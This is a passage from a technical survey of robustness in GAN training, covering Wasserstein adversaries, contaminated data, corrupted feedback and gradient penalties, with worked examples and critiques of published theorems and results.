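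The small weight on the perturbed data keeps the discriminator informative. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz critic weights the original data by $1-\lambda$ and the perturbed data by $\lambda$. The adversary can lower the value of the game by at most $2\lambda\rho$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the generator's signal can vanish only when the distance between the real and generated distributions is below $0.2\rho$, compared with $2\rho$ for a critic trained on perturbed data alone.

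For the original GAN loss, Zhang and colleagues show that the generator reaches its optimum when the mixture of the real data and their worst-case version equals the corresponding mixture for the generated data. The proof treats the worst-case distributions as fixed, although they depend on the discriminator. The real and generated data can still differ when the mixtures are equal, but if the mixtures put weight 0.9 on the data and 0.1 on the worst-case version, the total variation distance between the real and generated data is at most 1/9.

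### What the generalisation theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues also claim to prove that Robust GAN generalises better from the training data than an ordinary GAN. With probability at least $1-\delta$, they bound the gap between a discriminator's performance on the training data and on the true distribution by

$$a\,\sigma+(1-a)\,\epsilon_S+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\log 2+2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the largest difference in loss between a training image and a perturbed training image, and $M$ is the maximum loss. The theorem divides the space of images into $K$ regions in which the loss varies by at most $\epsilon_S$. The number $a$ reflects how much of that space lies close to a training image.

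The theorem assumes the same $K$ and $\epsilon_S$ for both discriminators, and the version with the full proof also uses the same $a$. So the comparison depends only on whether robust training reduces $\sigma$. According to the proof, the robust discriminator has the lower combined loss on original and perturbed images, while the ordinary one has the lower loss on original images. The robust discriminator must therefore have the lower loss on perturbed images.

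That is correct for averages over the training set, if training finds the exact optimum. But $\sigma$ is a maximum, and it can be higher even when the average is lower. Suppose there are two training images, and the ordinary discriminator has a loss of 0.10 on each original and 1.0 on each perturbed copy. The robust discriminator has a loss of 0.11 on each original, 0.3 on one copy and 1.4 on the other. Its average loss on the copies, 0.85, is lower, and so is its combined loss with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Yet its $\sigma$ is 1.29, compared with 0.9 for the ordinary discriminator.

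The theorem also requires that no data from the other class lie within the perturbation distance of a training image. This is reasonable for photographs of cats and lorries, but a GAN is trained to bring its two classes together, so the assumption becomes less realistic as the generator improves. With 50,000 training images, the last term is below the maximum loss only if $K$ is less than about 36,000, which is probably far too few regions for the space of photographs. Even if all the assumptions held, a smaller upper bound would not prove that the gap is smaller.

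### Image quality on CIFAR-10

The case for Robust GAN therefore rests on its experiments, which use two common measures of image quality. The inception score is high if a pretrained classifier assigns confident labels to individual images and a wide range of labels to the whole set. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to the classifier's internal features on real images and the other to its features on generated images. A lower FID is better.

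Zhang and colleagues added their perturbations to WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, using a residual network. On CIFAR-10, the inception score rose from 7.76 to 8.25 and the FID fell from 22.19 to 19.79. On STL-10, the inception score rose only from 9.06 to 9.16, and the FID fell from 42.60 to 39.62. When the networks also received CIFAR-10's class labels, the method raised the inception score of a GAN with spectral normalisation from 8.37 to 8.65.

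The next table shows the CIFAR-10 inception scores for four GANs with different parts of the method switched on. DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and Banach WGAN is a Wasserstein GAN that can use other norms to measure distances between images.

| Perturbation | WGAN-GP | WGAN-GP, residual | DCGAN | Banach WGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.77 | 7.76 | 5.70 | 8.08 |
| Random noise | 5.82 | 7.75 | 5.76 | 8.03 |
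| Generator only | 5.89 | 7.86 | 5.80 | 8.11 |
| Discriminator only | 5.87 | 8.01 | 6.02 | 8.23 |
| Both | 5.91 | 8.25 | 6.11 | 8.40 |

Random noise of the same size made almost no difference, so the direction of the perturbations matters. Training only the discriminator robustly helped more than training only the generator robustly in three of the four GANs. For the residual network, the generator's gain of 0.10 is smaller than the reported standard deviation of 0.13. The perturbations of the generator's noise are also tiny, since a Gaussian noise vector with 100 entries has a typical length of 10, a thousand times $\varepsilon_1$.

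Some of the improvement may come from tuning. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight from six values and the perturbation sizes from ten, and otherwise kept the baselines' settings. The results were more sensitive to the size of the image perturbations than to the size of the noise perturbations.

All these figures measure the quality of generated images, not the discriminator's accuracy under attack, so they are not evidence of robustness in the sense of the earlier classifier experiments. In the closest test, which gave the generator worst-case noise, the inception scores of most ordinary GANs fell, while those of the robust versions stayed about the same. In a journal version of the paper, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2023) again report substantial and consistent gains over five GANs.

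### An adversary who changes the real data

An adversary against the generator moves the real data within a Wasserstein ball, and the discriminator then trains on the altered data. The generator minimises a value that both the adversary and the discriminator maximise. Husain (2020), in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*, analyses this game for a large family of GAN losses of the form

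$$\mathrm{GAN}_H(P,P_G)=\sup_{h\in H}\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[h]-\mathbb{E}_{P_G}[f^*(h)]\big\},$$

where $H$ is the set of available discriminators and the function $f^*$ depends on the type of GAN. The Wasserstein GAN has $f^*(h)=h$. The original GAN has $h=\log D$ and $f^*(h)=-\log(1-e^h)$.

For a Wasserstein ball with the plain distance as the cost, Husain's Theorem 3 says that

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,P_r)\le\rho}\mathrm{GAN}_H(Q,P_G)\;\le\;\mathrm{GAN}_H(P_r,P_G)+\rho\,\sup_{h\in H}\mathrm{Lip}(h),$$

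where $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ is the Lipschitz constant of $h$. The proof in this case is short. For a fixed $h$, moving the real data by an average distance of $\rho$ raises $\mathbb{E}[h]$ by at most $\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$. The other term depends only on the generated data and does not change. Taking the largest value over all $h$ gives the theorem.

For a Wasserstein GAN with a 1-Lipschitz critic, the bound is the ordinary distance plus $\rho$. Since $\rho$ does not depend on the generator, ordinary training already minimises the bound without running an attack. In the parallel lines example, the adversary attains the bound by moving the real line directly away from the generated one. This leaves the generator's signal intact, whereas an adversary that makes the real and generated data look alike can remove it completely.

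The bound and the protection are both useless if the discriminators can be arbitrarily steep. Suppose the real data lie on a line, the generator has reproduced it exactly, and the adversary shifts the real data sideways by 0.001. The Wasserstein distance rises by only 0.001, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence jumps from 0 to its maximum.

The full theorem covers balls based on any integral probability metric (IPM). An IPM is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over all functions in a chosen set $F$. The theorem replaces the Lipschitz constant with the factor by which one must enlarge $F$ before its closed convex hull contains $h$. If $F$ is the set of discriminators, this factor is at most 1, and the bound is the ordinary GAN value plus $\rho$.

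Husain sees this as a trade-off between discrimination and robustness. If $H$ contains every function, the ball shrinks to the original data, and the guarantee covers no changes. If $H$ contains only constants, the ball includes every distribution, but the discriminator can't tell any two apart. Linear critics with a slope of at most 1 are an intermediate case. They compare only means, so the guarantee covers any change that moves the mean by at most $\rho$, but the generator learns only the data's mean.

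The theorem limits the value of the game for a given generator. It does not guarantee that training finds a good generator, and Husain reports no experiments. The paper's other two theorems are about regularised loss functions in general, and one consequence describes how much a penalised critic loses when an adversary moves the real or generated data.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, use a generative model as the adversary. The model is a transport map from a continuous distribution to the worst-case distribution for a given risk. Once trained, it can produce new worst-case samples, whereas the attack in WRM alters the training examples one at a time.

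### Learning from contaminated data

The same reasoning applies if someone has already altered the training data and the generator must learn the clean distribution. Liu and Loh (2021), in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, study this problem for distributions with unknown parameters. The true distribution is $P_{\theta^*}$, but the sample comes from some $P$ within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of it. Every data point may have moved, whereas the classical theory of outliers assumes that only a fraction of the data is bad.

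Suppose first that the sample is unlimited, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that bring the generated distribution closest to $P$. The true parameters achieve a distance of at most $\rho$, so $\hat\theta$ does too, and the triangle inequality gives

$$W(P_{\theta^*},P_{\hat\theta})\le W(P_{\theta^*},P)+W(P,P_{\hat\theta})\le 2\rho.$$

For Gaussians with the same covariance, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between their means, so the estimated mean is off by at most $2\rho$. The ordinary mean of $P$ does better in this idealised setting, since moving data by an average distance of $\rho$ shifts the mean by at most $\rho$. In finite samples, however, a few very distant points can dominate the ordinary mean.

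Finite samples are also a problem for the unrestricted Wasserstein distance, because of the slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate mentioned earlier, where $n$ is the sample size and $d$ the dimension of the data. Liu and Loh therefore use a weaker critic, a network with a sigmoid first layer and limits on all its weights. For a Gaussian with known covariance, the estimated mean then has an error of order

$$\max\big\{2^L\sqrt{d/n},\;\rho\big\},$$

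where $L$ is the number of layers. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors. The bound is tightest for a single layer, because a larger class of critics is harder to estimate from a sample. All this assumes that training finds the global optimum of the GAN, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

In their simulations, Liu and Loh drew 90% of the data from a Gaussian and 10% from another distribution. With Cauchy outliers, which are often extremely large, the GAN's squared error in 40 dimensions with 10,000 data points was 0.08, compared with 16.2 for the sample mean. With a shifted Gaussian as the contamination, the errors were 0.06 and 1.69.

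In Liu and Loh's table, the sample mean beat the GAN in 14 of 16 settings with milder contamination from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell shape, although they write that the GAN consistently outperforms the sample mean. The theorem also does not explain why the GAN succeeds with Cauchy outliers, because a Cauchy distribution has no finite mean and so lies at an infinite Wasserstein distance from any Gaussian. The GAN probably succeeds because its critic is bounded, so no outlier, however far away, can change the critic's average score by more than a small amount.

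An unbounded Lipschitz critic gives weaker protection. It limits how strongly an outlier can pull on the generator, but the outlier's contribution to the distance still grows in proportion to how far away it is. This protection was enough in the simulations in *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026), where 1% to 4% of the data were heavy-tailed outliers. The Wasserstein GAN's typical error was about 0.06, versus about 0.39 for a baseline that compares cumulative distributions.

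Neither kind of critic can help much if a large part of the data comes from another distribution. The radius $\rho$ is then large, and a generator that matches the data well also reproduces the contamination. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) shows this with generative models trained on MNIST digits mixed with Japanese characters. Losses based on a sliced Wasserstein distance or on maximum mean discrepancy, another IPM, did not detect the contamination. At 80% contamination, the model trained with maximum mean discrepancy had a test error of 0.046.

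The proposed remedy checks a tenth of the 10,000 samples and uses the result to give suspicious samples less weight. This consistently recovered clean digits. But at 80% contamination, training only on the samples that passed the check did about as well, with an error of 0.0023. *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) removes suspicious samples before training. With 15% of the MNIST images corrupted, this reduced a diffusion model's FID to between a quarter and a third of its previous value, but had little effect when the data were clean.

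WRM does not solve this problem, because its ball surrounds the training set, including any contaminated examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues for modelling contamination and test-time shift separately, because contamination occurs before the model is chosen and the shift occurs afterwards. Robust GAN has the same limitation, so its discriminator learns to treat contaminated training images, and slightly altered copies of them, as real.

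### Corrupted feedback

Xu, Li and Jegelka (2018), in *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries*, leave the data alone and let the adversary corrupt the discriminator's output on its way to the generator. In the simplest case, the generator receives $1-D(x)$ instead of $D(x)$ with probability $p$. The discriminator itself trains on correct data. If it is optimal, the generator in the original GAN minimises

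$$2\,\mathrm{JS}(P_r,P_G)-\log 4-p\,\big\{\mathrm{KL}(P_r\|P_G)+\mathrm{KL}(P_G\|P_r)\big\}.$$

Only the KL divergences are unbounded, so for any $p>0$ the generator can make the objective arbitrarily low by ceasing to produce part of the data. Suppose the data consist of two equally common digits and $p=0.4$. A generator that produces one digit 95% of the time has an objective about 0.25 lower than one that matches the data.

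Despite this result, matching the data is still a local optimum when $p$ is below 1/4, because twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences when $P_G$ is close to $P_r$. But real and generated images rarely overlap at the start of training, so a generator may never get near this optimum.

Xu and colleagues fix the problem by replacing the logarithm with a function that is antisymmetric around 1/2, such as $D-1/2$. Flipping an output then changes its sign but not its size, so the average feedback is $1-2p$ times the feedback without flips. At $p=0.4$, the feedback is five times weaker but still has the correct sign. An adversary that exchanges a share $p$ of the real and generated data multiplies the critic's advantage by the same factor.

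The guarantee extends to any corruption of the output, as long as the output is uncorrupted more than half of the time. With antisymmetric functions, the best discriminator outputs only 0 or 1 wherever the two densities differ, so no corruption is worse than flipping the output. However, with $D-1/2$ and an unrestricted discriminator, the value of the game is the total variation distance. This distance gives the generator no gradient when real and generated data do not overlap, so the optimum may be correct but hard to reach.

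In an experiment with eight Gaussian clusters and $p=0.4$, a GAN with an antisymmetric function learned all eight clusters, while the standard GAN did not. On MNIST, the adversary flipped, squared or took the square root of the output, each with probability 0.1. Without weight clipping, the standard GAN collapsed to what looked like a single image, while the modified one still produced good digits. Clipping made the standard GAN more stable, but it still failed under attack at every threshold above 0.1.

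The modified losses made little difference to image quality without an attack. On CIFAR-10, three versions with a gradient penalty had inception scores between 7.76 and 7.93, compared with 7.86 for WGAN-GP with a residual network. That baseline is 0.10 higher than the one in the Robust GAN experiments, so about a fifth of Robust GAN's reported gain of 0.49 could come from a weaker baseline.

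## Lipschitz limits and gradient penalties as protection against a Wasserstein adversary

Most GAN training limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change with its input, usually for stability, and doesn't include adversarial attacks on the discriminator. Some of these limits approximate training against a Wasserstein adversary without searching for worst-case inputs.

### From the surrogate loss to a gradient penalty

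Near a data point $z_0$, replace the loss with its tangent plane, and let $g$ be the gradient there. An adversary who moves the point by $u$ gains $g^\top u$ and incurs a penalty of $\gamma\|u\|^2$. The best move is $u=g/(2\gamma)$, so

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\approx\ell(\theta;z_0)+\frac{\|g\|^2}{4\gamma}.$$

In the one-number example with $\gamma=2$, this gives $0.5+0.125=0.625$, slightly below the true surrogate loss of 0.667. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$ and $2\gamma>L$, the adversary's true gain lies between $\|g\|^2/(4\gamma+2L)$ and $\|g\|^2/(4\gamma-2L)$. The approximation is therefore accurate when $\gamma$ is much larger than $L$, meaning that the adversary is weak.

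A critic $f$ has the loss $-f$ on real data and $f$ on generated data. Its average surrogate loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_G}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{P_r}[f]+\frac1{4\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_r}\|\nabla f\|^2+\mathbb{E}_{P_G}\|\nabla f\|^2\Big).$$

GAN researchers call the mean squared gradient on real data the R1 penalty and the one on generated data the R2 penalty. They usually give each a weight of $\lambda/2$, which corresponds to $\gamma=1/(2\lambda)$. If the adversary can alter only the real data, only the R1 penalty arises.

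*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) uses this combination, a Wasserstein critic with an R1 penalty on real market data, and sets $\lambda=10$. This corresponds to $\gamma=0.05$, so the surrogate loss is guaranteed to have a single peak only if $L$ is below 0.1. The implied adversary moves each real data point by ten times the critic's gradient. This is a large distance unless the critic is very flat, so the penalty may approximate the surrogate loss poorly.

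The original GAN loss leads to a slightly different penalty. If $D$ is the logistic function of a score $f$, the loss $-\log D(x)$ on a real image has the gradient $-(1-D(x))\nabla f(x)$, so the penalty multiplies the squared gradient norm of the score by $(1-D(x))^2$. R1 leaves this factor out. For a real image with $D(x)=0.99$, the factor is 0.0001, so a WRM adversary can barely increase the loss by moving the image slightly, but R1 still penalises the score's gradient there at full weight.

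### The generator's signal under a fixed price

The penalised adversary leaves the generator a signal at distances where the fixed-budget adversary from the previous section removes it. Take the two parallel lines at distance $a$ and a critic with a constant slope $s$ from one to the other. The difference between its average scores on the two lines is $sa$, and the two penalties together subtract $s^2/(2\gamma)$, so the best slope is $\gamma a$. With $\gamma=1/2$ and $a=1$, the slope is 0.5, and the adversary moves each line by 0.5, so that they meet in the middle. At $a=0.1$ the slope is still 0.05. The generator's signal shrinks in proportion to the distance and disappears only when the lines coincide, whereas a fixed budget of $\rho$ removes it as soon as $a$ is below $2\rho$.

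The first-order formula is exact for a critic with constant slope, but the penalty can miss the steep parts of a curved critic. Suppose the critic is flat within 0.1 of each line and rises by 1,000 in between, so that R1 and R2 are both zero. A real adversary would move the data across the steep part. Whatever the critic, it can move both lines to the midpoint at a total penalty of $\gamma a^2/2$, so no critic can have a robust value above 0.25 in this example. The regularised objective would nevertheless give this critic a value of 1,000. A gradient penalty at the data points thus protects against small moves, but it protects against larger ones only if the network happens to be smooth between the data points.

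### Squared and unsquared penalties

With a fixed budget instead of a fixed penalty, the gradient term loses its square. If $G^2$ is the mean squared gradient norm and $r$ the radius as a distance, minimising $\gamma r^2+G^2/(4\gamma)$ over $\gamma$ gives $rG$, the small-ball formula from the section on certificates. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove a version for every order $p$ of the Wasserstein distance. The penalty is

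$$r\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla\ell(z_i)\|^{q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

and the error shrinks faster than $r$ does. In the earlier example of two images with gradient norms of 3 and 1, the penalty rises from $2.24r$ at order 2 to $3r$ at order 1, where the adversary spends its whole budget on the steeper image.

Gao and colleagues applied the order-2 version to a Wasserstein GAN. An adversary moves the real data within a small ball, which adds the root mean square of the critic's gradient norms as a penalty. They also added a soft Lipschitz limit, which penalises the critic when its scores for a real and a generated image differ by more than the distance between the two images. On CIFAR-10, this GAN learned faster than one with weight clipping and reached a higher inception score. Training with the soft limit alone did not converge. On 10,000 photographs of cats, they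 saw little variety in the clipped GAN's images and found their own GAN's images more realistic.

This is early evidence that the gradient term is useful in GANs, but it supports the theory less strongly because the order-2 theorem requires a continuous gradient and the critic used ReLUs, whose gradients are discontinuous. The printed algorithm also takes the gradient with respect to the critic's weights, whereas the derivation requires it with respect to the image.

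### When the Lipschitz bound is exact

Within an order-1 ball of any radius $\rho$, the average loss rises by at most $\rho$ times the loss's Lipschitz constant, which is the bound behind Husain's GAN theorem. The adversary attains this bound only if it can use its whole budget where the loss rises at the maximum rate. Suppose all the data are at 0, and the loss has a slope of 3 up to 0.1 and a slope of 1 after that. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can raise the average loss by 0.3, which equals the bound. With a budget of 1, it can raise the average loss by only 1.2, while the bound is 3.

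Gao and colleagues prove equality at every radius for linear predictors whose loss gets as steep as its Lipschitz constant far from the origin. The loss need not be convex, and the logistic loss from the first section is one example. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, prove equality for any convex loss, even if it isn't a function of a linear predictor. A convex function that is rising along a line never becomes less steep, so moving a tiny share of the data very far works as it did for the logistic loss.

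A critic rarely meets this condition. Its loss is $-f$ on real data and $f$ on generated data, and both are convex only if $f$ is linear. The space also has to be unbounded, but pixel values have a fixed range.

For losses that are not convex, Cranko and colleagues limit the error of the Lipschitz bound with the convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds the loss. If the envelope has Lipschitz constant $K$ and the loss is higher than the envelope by $v$ on average, the adversary gains at least $K\rho-v$. They also found that the Lipschitz bound was close to the loss under PGD for 100 randomly generated kernel classifiers on MNIST. A trained deep network may behave differently, and computing its Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard.

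### Husain's exact penalty

Husain's Theorem 1 replaces the Lipschitz bound with an equality. For an order-1 Wasserstein ball around $P$ and a function $h$, it is

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[h]=\mathbb{E}_P[h]+\inf_{h_1+h_2=h}\Big\{\sup h_1-\mathbb{E}_P[h_1]+\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(h_2)\Big\}.$$

The infimum is over all ways to write $h$ as $h_1 + h_2$. Each split gives an upper bound on the adversary's gain, because the adversary can do no better on $h_1$ than to move all the data to the maximum of $h_1$, and it gains at most $\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(h_2)$ on $h_2$. By the theorem, the infimum of these bounds equals the adversary's gain. The proof introduces a multiplier for the radius, as in the duality result for WRM, and then exchanges the supremum and the infimum.

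Husain's example is $h(t)=\sin 2t+t$, with normally distributed data centred at 0 and $\rho=1$. The steepest slope is 3, so the Lipschitz bound on the adversary's gain is 3. Now let $h_1=\sin 2t$ and $h_2=t$. The sine has a maximum of 1 and an average of 0, and $t$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the gain is at most $1+1=2$. (The theorem assumes bounded functions and this one is unbounded, but the duality result from the second section gives the same limit at $\gamma=1$.)

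If the data lie close enough to 0, the adversary can reach a gain of 2. It moves every point to the first peak of the sine, at about 0.785, and gains about 1.785. It then uses the remaining 0.215 of its budget to move a tiny share of the data very far to the right, by whole periods of the sine, which adds another 0.215. The adversary cannot keep gaining 3 per unit of distance because the steep parts of $h$ are too short.

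The difference grows with the radius. At $\rho=10$ the Lipschitz bound is 30, while the same split gives 11. The convex envelope of $h$ is $t-1$, so the adversary can gain at least 9 by the bound of Cranko and colleagues. The Lipschitz bound therefore overstates the adversary's gain about threefold. A Lipschitz penalty would make a critic with short, steep ripples flatter than protection against this adversary requires.

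Husain's theorem also covers balls based on other integral probability metrics, each with its own penalty. For total variation, the upper bound depends on the largest absolute value of $h$ after subtracting the best constant. For the Fisher metric, it depends on the standard deviation of $h$, and for the Sobolev metric, on the root mean square of its gradient norm under a chosen distribution $\mu$. The Sobolev penalty resembles R1, and Husain uses this resemblance to interpret zero-centred gradient penalties in terms of robustness.

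The interpretation has little content if $\mu$ is a finite training set, as it is for R1 in practice. A function can have zero gradient at every training image and take any values elsewhere. Some permitted function therefore separates the training distribution from any altered version by an arbitrarily large amount, so the Sobolev ball contains only the training distribution. The flat critic with a steep middle was possible because of the same lack of constraint away from the training images.

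### Does an optimal critic keep its signs?

Husain's second theorem describes when the simple penalty $\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ is exact. According to Husain, this happens if and only if there is a distribution $\mu$ for which $h$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\hat h]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat h]+\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(\hat h)$$

over all functions $\hat h$. Husain calls this the objective of the discriminator in penalty-based GANs, with $P$ as the generated data and $\mu$ as the real data, and concludes that such a discriminator is robust.

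Multiplying $\hat h$ by a positive constant multiplies every term of this objective by the same constant. If the objective is negative for some function, scaling that function up makes the objective as low as one likes, so there is no minimum. This happens whenever $W(P,\mu)$ is greater than $\rho$. If the distance is less than $\rho$, the objective is positive for every non-constant function, and only constants reach the minimum of 0. A non-constant minimiser can therefore exist only when the distance between the real and generated data is exactly $\rho$. A GAN's generator keeps changing this distance, so the condition would hold at most for a moment.

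The theorem still holds because $\mu$ can be any distribution. A minimiser satisfies $\mathbb{E}_\mu[h]=\mathbb{E}_P[h]+\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$, so $\mu$ is the adversary's worst case. The Lipschitz bound is exact when some distribution in the ball attains it.

Squaring the penalty removes the scaling problem. If $\tfrac\lambda2\mathrm{Lip}(\hat h)^2$ replaces the last term, the best critic has a Lipschitz constant of $W/\lambda$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated data. For this critic, the Lipschitz bound is exact at every budget $\rho$ up to $W$, because the adversary can attain it by moving a fraction $\rho/W$ of the generated data onto the real data along an optimal transport plan.

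Corollary 2 applies the theorem to both classes. For a minimiser $h^*$ with real data $P_+$ and generated data $P_-$, it gives

$$\inf_{Q:\,W(Q,P_+)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[h^*]=\mathbb{E}_{P_+}[h^*]-\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(h^*),$$

and the corresponding maximum around $P_-$ is $\mathbb{E}_{P_-}[h^*]+\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(h^*)$. Husain infers that the classifier stays positive near the real data and negative near the generated data.

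The corollary does not support this. For a non-constant minimiser, the average real score exceeds the average generated score by exactly $\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(h^*)$. The adversary can therefore lower the average real score to the original generated average and raise the average generated score to the original real average. For example, with two lines a distance 1 apart, $\rho=1$, and scores of 0.5 on the real line and −0.5 on the generated one, the adversary can reverse the signs of both averages, to −0.5 for real data and 0.5 for generated data. Adding a constant to the critic cannot help, because it shifts all the scores equally.

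A critic's average scores also don't show how it ranks individual images. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, point out that even without an attack, an optimal critic can score some generated points above some real ones. For example, let the real data be at 0 and 5, and the generated data at 1 and 10. The Wasserstein distance is 3, and the critic $f(x)=-x$ attains it. But this critic scores the generated point at 1 as −1 and the real point at 5 as −5, so any threshold that accepts both real points also accepts the generated point at 1.

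### The reviewers' doubts

The four NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of Husain's paper liked its unified treatment of different balls but doubted its usefulness. One called the GAN section probably the paper's greatest weakness and asked, "What do we want to be robust to, and why?" The same reviewer noted that Gao and colleagues had already studied GAN penalties as a form of distributional robustness. Others wanted experiments or advice on how to train a better discriminator.

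Husain's reply offered a certificate: if the average score $\mathbb{E}_P[h]$ is at least $\rho\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$, the average stays non-negative for every distribution in the ball. The certificate is correct and requires neither Theorem 2 nor an optimal critic. For example, with an average of 2, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a radius of 1.5, no adversary can push the average below 0.5. As with the certificates for WRM, many individual images may still have negative scores.

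Husain also argued that a classifier trained on data from a GAN with a regularised discriminator will be robust. This conclusion needs the further assumption that the classifier's loss has a small Lipschitz constant. The GAN theorem limits how far the generated data are from altered versions of the real data, but without that assumption, a small Wasserstein distance does not limit the classifier's loss. A classifier with a steep loss can fail on slightly altered images, whichever discriminator was used to produce its training data.

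The meta-review of Husain's paper said the reply had clarified the connection to adversarial robustness and recommended acceptance, but described the GAN results as "more tentative". It also noted that the Wasserstein case amounts to the familiar practice of bounding adversarial robustness with the Lipschitz constant.

### Clipping, penalties and spectral normalisation

By the Lipschitz bound, a regulariser protects the critic's average scores better the smaller the Lipschitz constant it guarantees.

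Weight clipping guarantees a Lipschitz constant, but its value depends on the architecture. For example, a ReLU critic for CIFAR-10 might have three fully connected hidden layers and every weight between −0.01 and 0.01. Multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch distances gives about 1.2 with 128 units per layer and about 74 with 512. Petzka and colleagues prove that almost no clipped ReLU network reaches the largest Lipschitz constant its architecture permits. To reach it, the entries in each column of the first weight matrix must all equal the clipping value or all equal its negative, and all later weights must equal the positive clipping value. An optimal critic always reaches its Lipschitz limit, so a clipped network can almost never represent one.

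WGAN-GP instead adds the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big],$$

where $\hat x$ is a random point on the line between a real and a generated image. The reason for the target of 1 is that an optimal, differentiable critic has exactly this slope along the lines that connect the pairs in the cheapest transport plan. But the program draws its pairs at random, and Petzka and colleagues show that between such pairs the optimal slope can be much lower. They also give an example in which the optimal critic isn't differentiable. With real data from a standard normal distribution, and generated data from an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, the function $-|x|$ is an optimal critic, and it has a kink in the middle of the real data.

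The target slope of 1 is also odd from the adversary's point of view, because a slope of 0 incurs the same penalty as a slope of 2, even though the adversary can gain nothing from a flat critic. An advantage over R1 is that the penalty also applies between the two data sets, where a critic might have a steep rise that R1 would miss.

Petzka and colleagues therefore penalise only slopes above 1, and call the result WGAN-LP. On two-dimensional toy data with $\lambda=5$, the critic's loss oscillated strongly under the two-sided penalty of WGAN-GP but fell smoothly to zero under the one-sided penalty. On CIFAR-10, both penalties worked at moderate weights, but the one-sided penalty gave the higher inception score at all five weights tried. Its best score during training was 7.99 at $\lambda=10$, compared with 7.84 for the two-sided penalty, and 7.72 at $\lambda=200$, compared with 7.47. With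 $\lambda=5$, the part of the two-sided penalty that comes from slopes below 1 almost vanished during training, so WGAN-GP behaves much like WGAN-LP when it works well.

Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the layer's spectral norm, which also appears in the generalisation bounds by Farnia and colleagues. With ReLUs, the whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Up to small errors in estimating the norms, this limit holds at every input, whereas a gradient penalty constrains the gradient only at sampled points. Spectral normalisation also takes much less computation. However, the network's true Lipschitz constant can be far below the product of the layers' norms, so the critic may be flatter than necessary and give the generator a weaker signal.

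### Finding the steepest pair by attack

A more direct approach penalises pairs of images whose scores differ by more than the distance between them. With randomly drawn pairs, Petzka and colleagues found this penalty very unstable on CIFAR-10. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, suspected that random pairs seldom come close to the worst violation, and searched for bad pairs with an attack. For each real or generated image $x$ in a batch, the program does the following:

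1. Draw a random direction $u$ of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of $|f(x)-f(x+r)|$ with respect to $r$ at $r=10u$, and rescale it to length 1.
3. Multiply the result by a random length between 0.1 and 10 to get the perturbation $r_{\rm adv}$.
4. Compute by how much the slope $|f(x)-f(x+r_{\rm adv})|/\|r_{\rm adv}\|$ exceeds 1, if at all.
5. Square the excess, multiply it by 100 and add it to the critic's loss.

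The method comes from virtual adversarial training, which makes a classifier's output stable around unlabelled images. The attack is weak. Because the critic's output is a single number, the gradient in step 2 is plus or minus the critic's own gradient at a random point ten units from $x$. The program follows that direction once and doesn't check whether another would be worse for the critic. Terjék chose the single step for speed, and with it the penalty takes about as much computation as WGAN-GP's.

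WRM's attack would move real images only towards lower scores, whereas Terjék's attack searches for steep slopes in either direction. Terjék's penalty is zero when the slope is below 1.

The next table gives average scores on CIFAR-10. Terjék ran only the last method for this comparison and copied the other figures from earlier papers, so differences in code and tuning may explain part of the gaps between scores.

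| Method | What it limits | Where | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | Slopes away from 1 | Between real and generated images | 7.86 | 18.86 |
| WGAN-LP | Slopes above 1 | Between real and generated images | 8.02 | Not given |
| Spectral normalisation | Stretch of each layer | Everywhere | 8.22 | 21.70 |
| Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization | Slopes above 1 | Between an image and its attacked copy | 8.34 | 12.96 |

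In a fairer comparison, Terjék also ran WGAN-LP in the same code. Its best final FID was 15.42, so the attack improved FID by about 2.5 points. The new method also worked with batch normalisation in the critic, with a best inception score of 8.71, compared with 6.29 for the WGAN-GP penalty. On 1024 × 1024 pixel photographs of faces, it did worse than that penalty, with a best FID of 14.65 against 8.69. Terjék suggests that the original code was tuned for the gradient penalty.

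The critic's gradient norm is the most informative figure for robustness. It settled at about 5, although the target was 1. The Lipschitz constant was therefore around 5 or higher, so an adversary could gain about five times as much per unit of distance as the method is meant to allow. WGAN-LP with $\lambda=0.1$ ended at about the same gradient norm, but the attack found many more violations in its critic. Terjék did not measure how well any critic separated real from generated images under attack.

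### Gradient penalties in current systems

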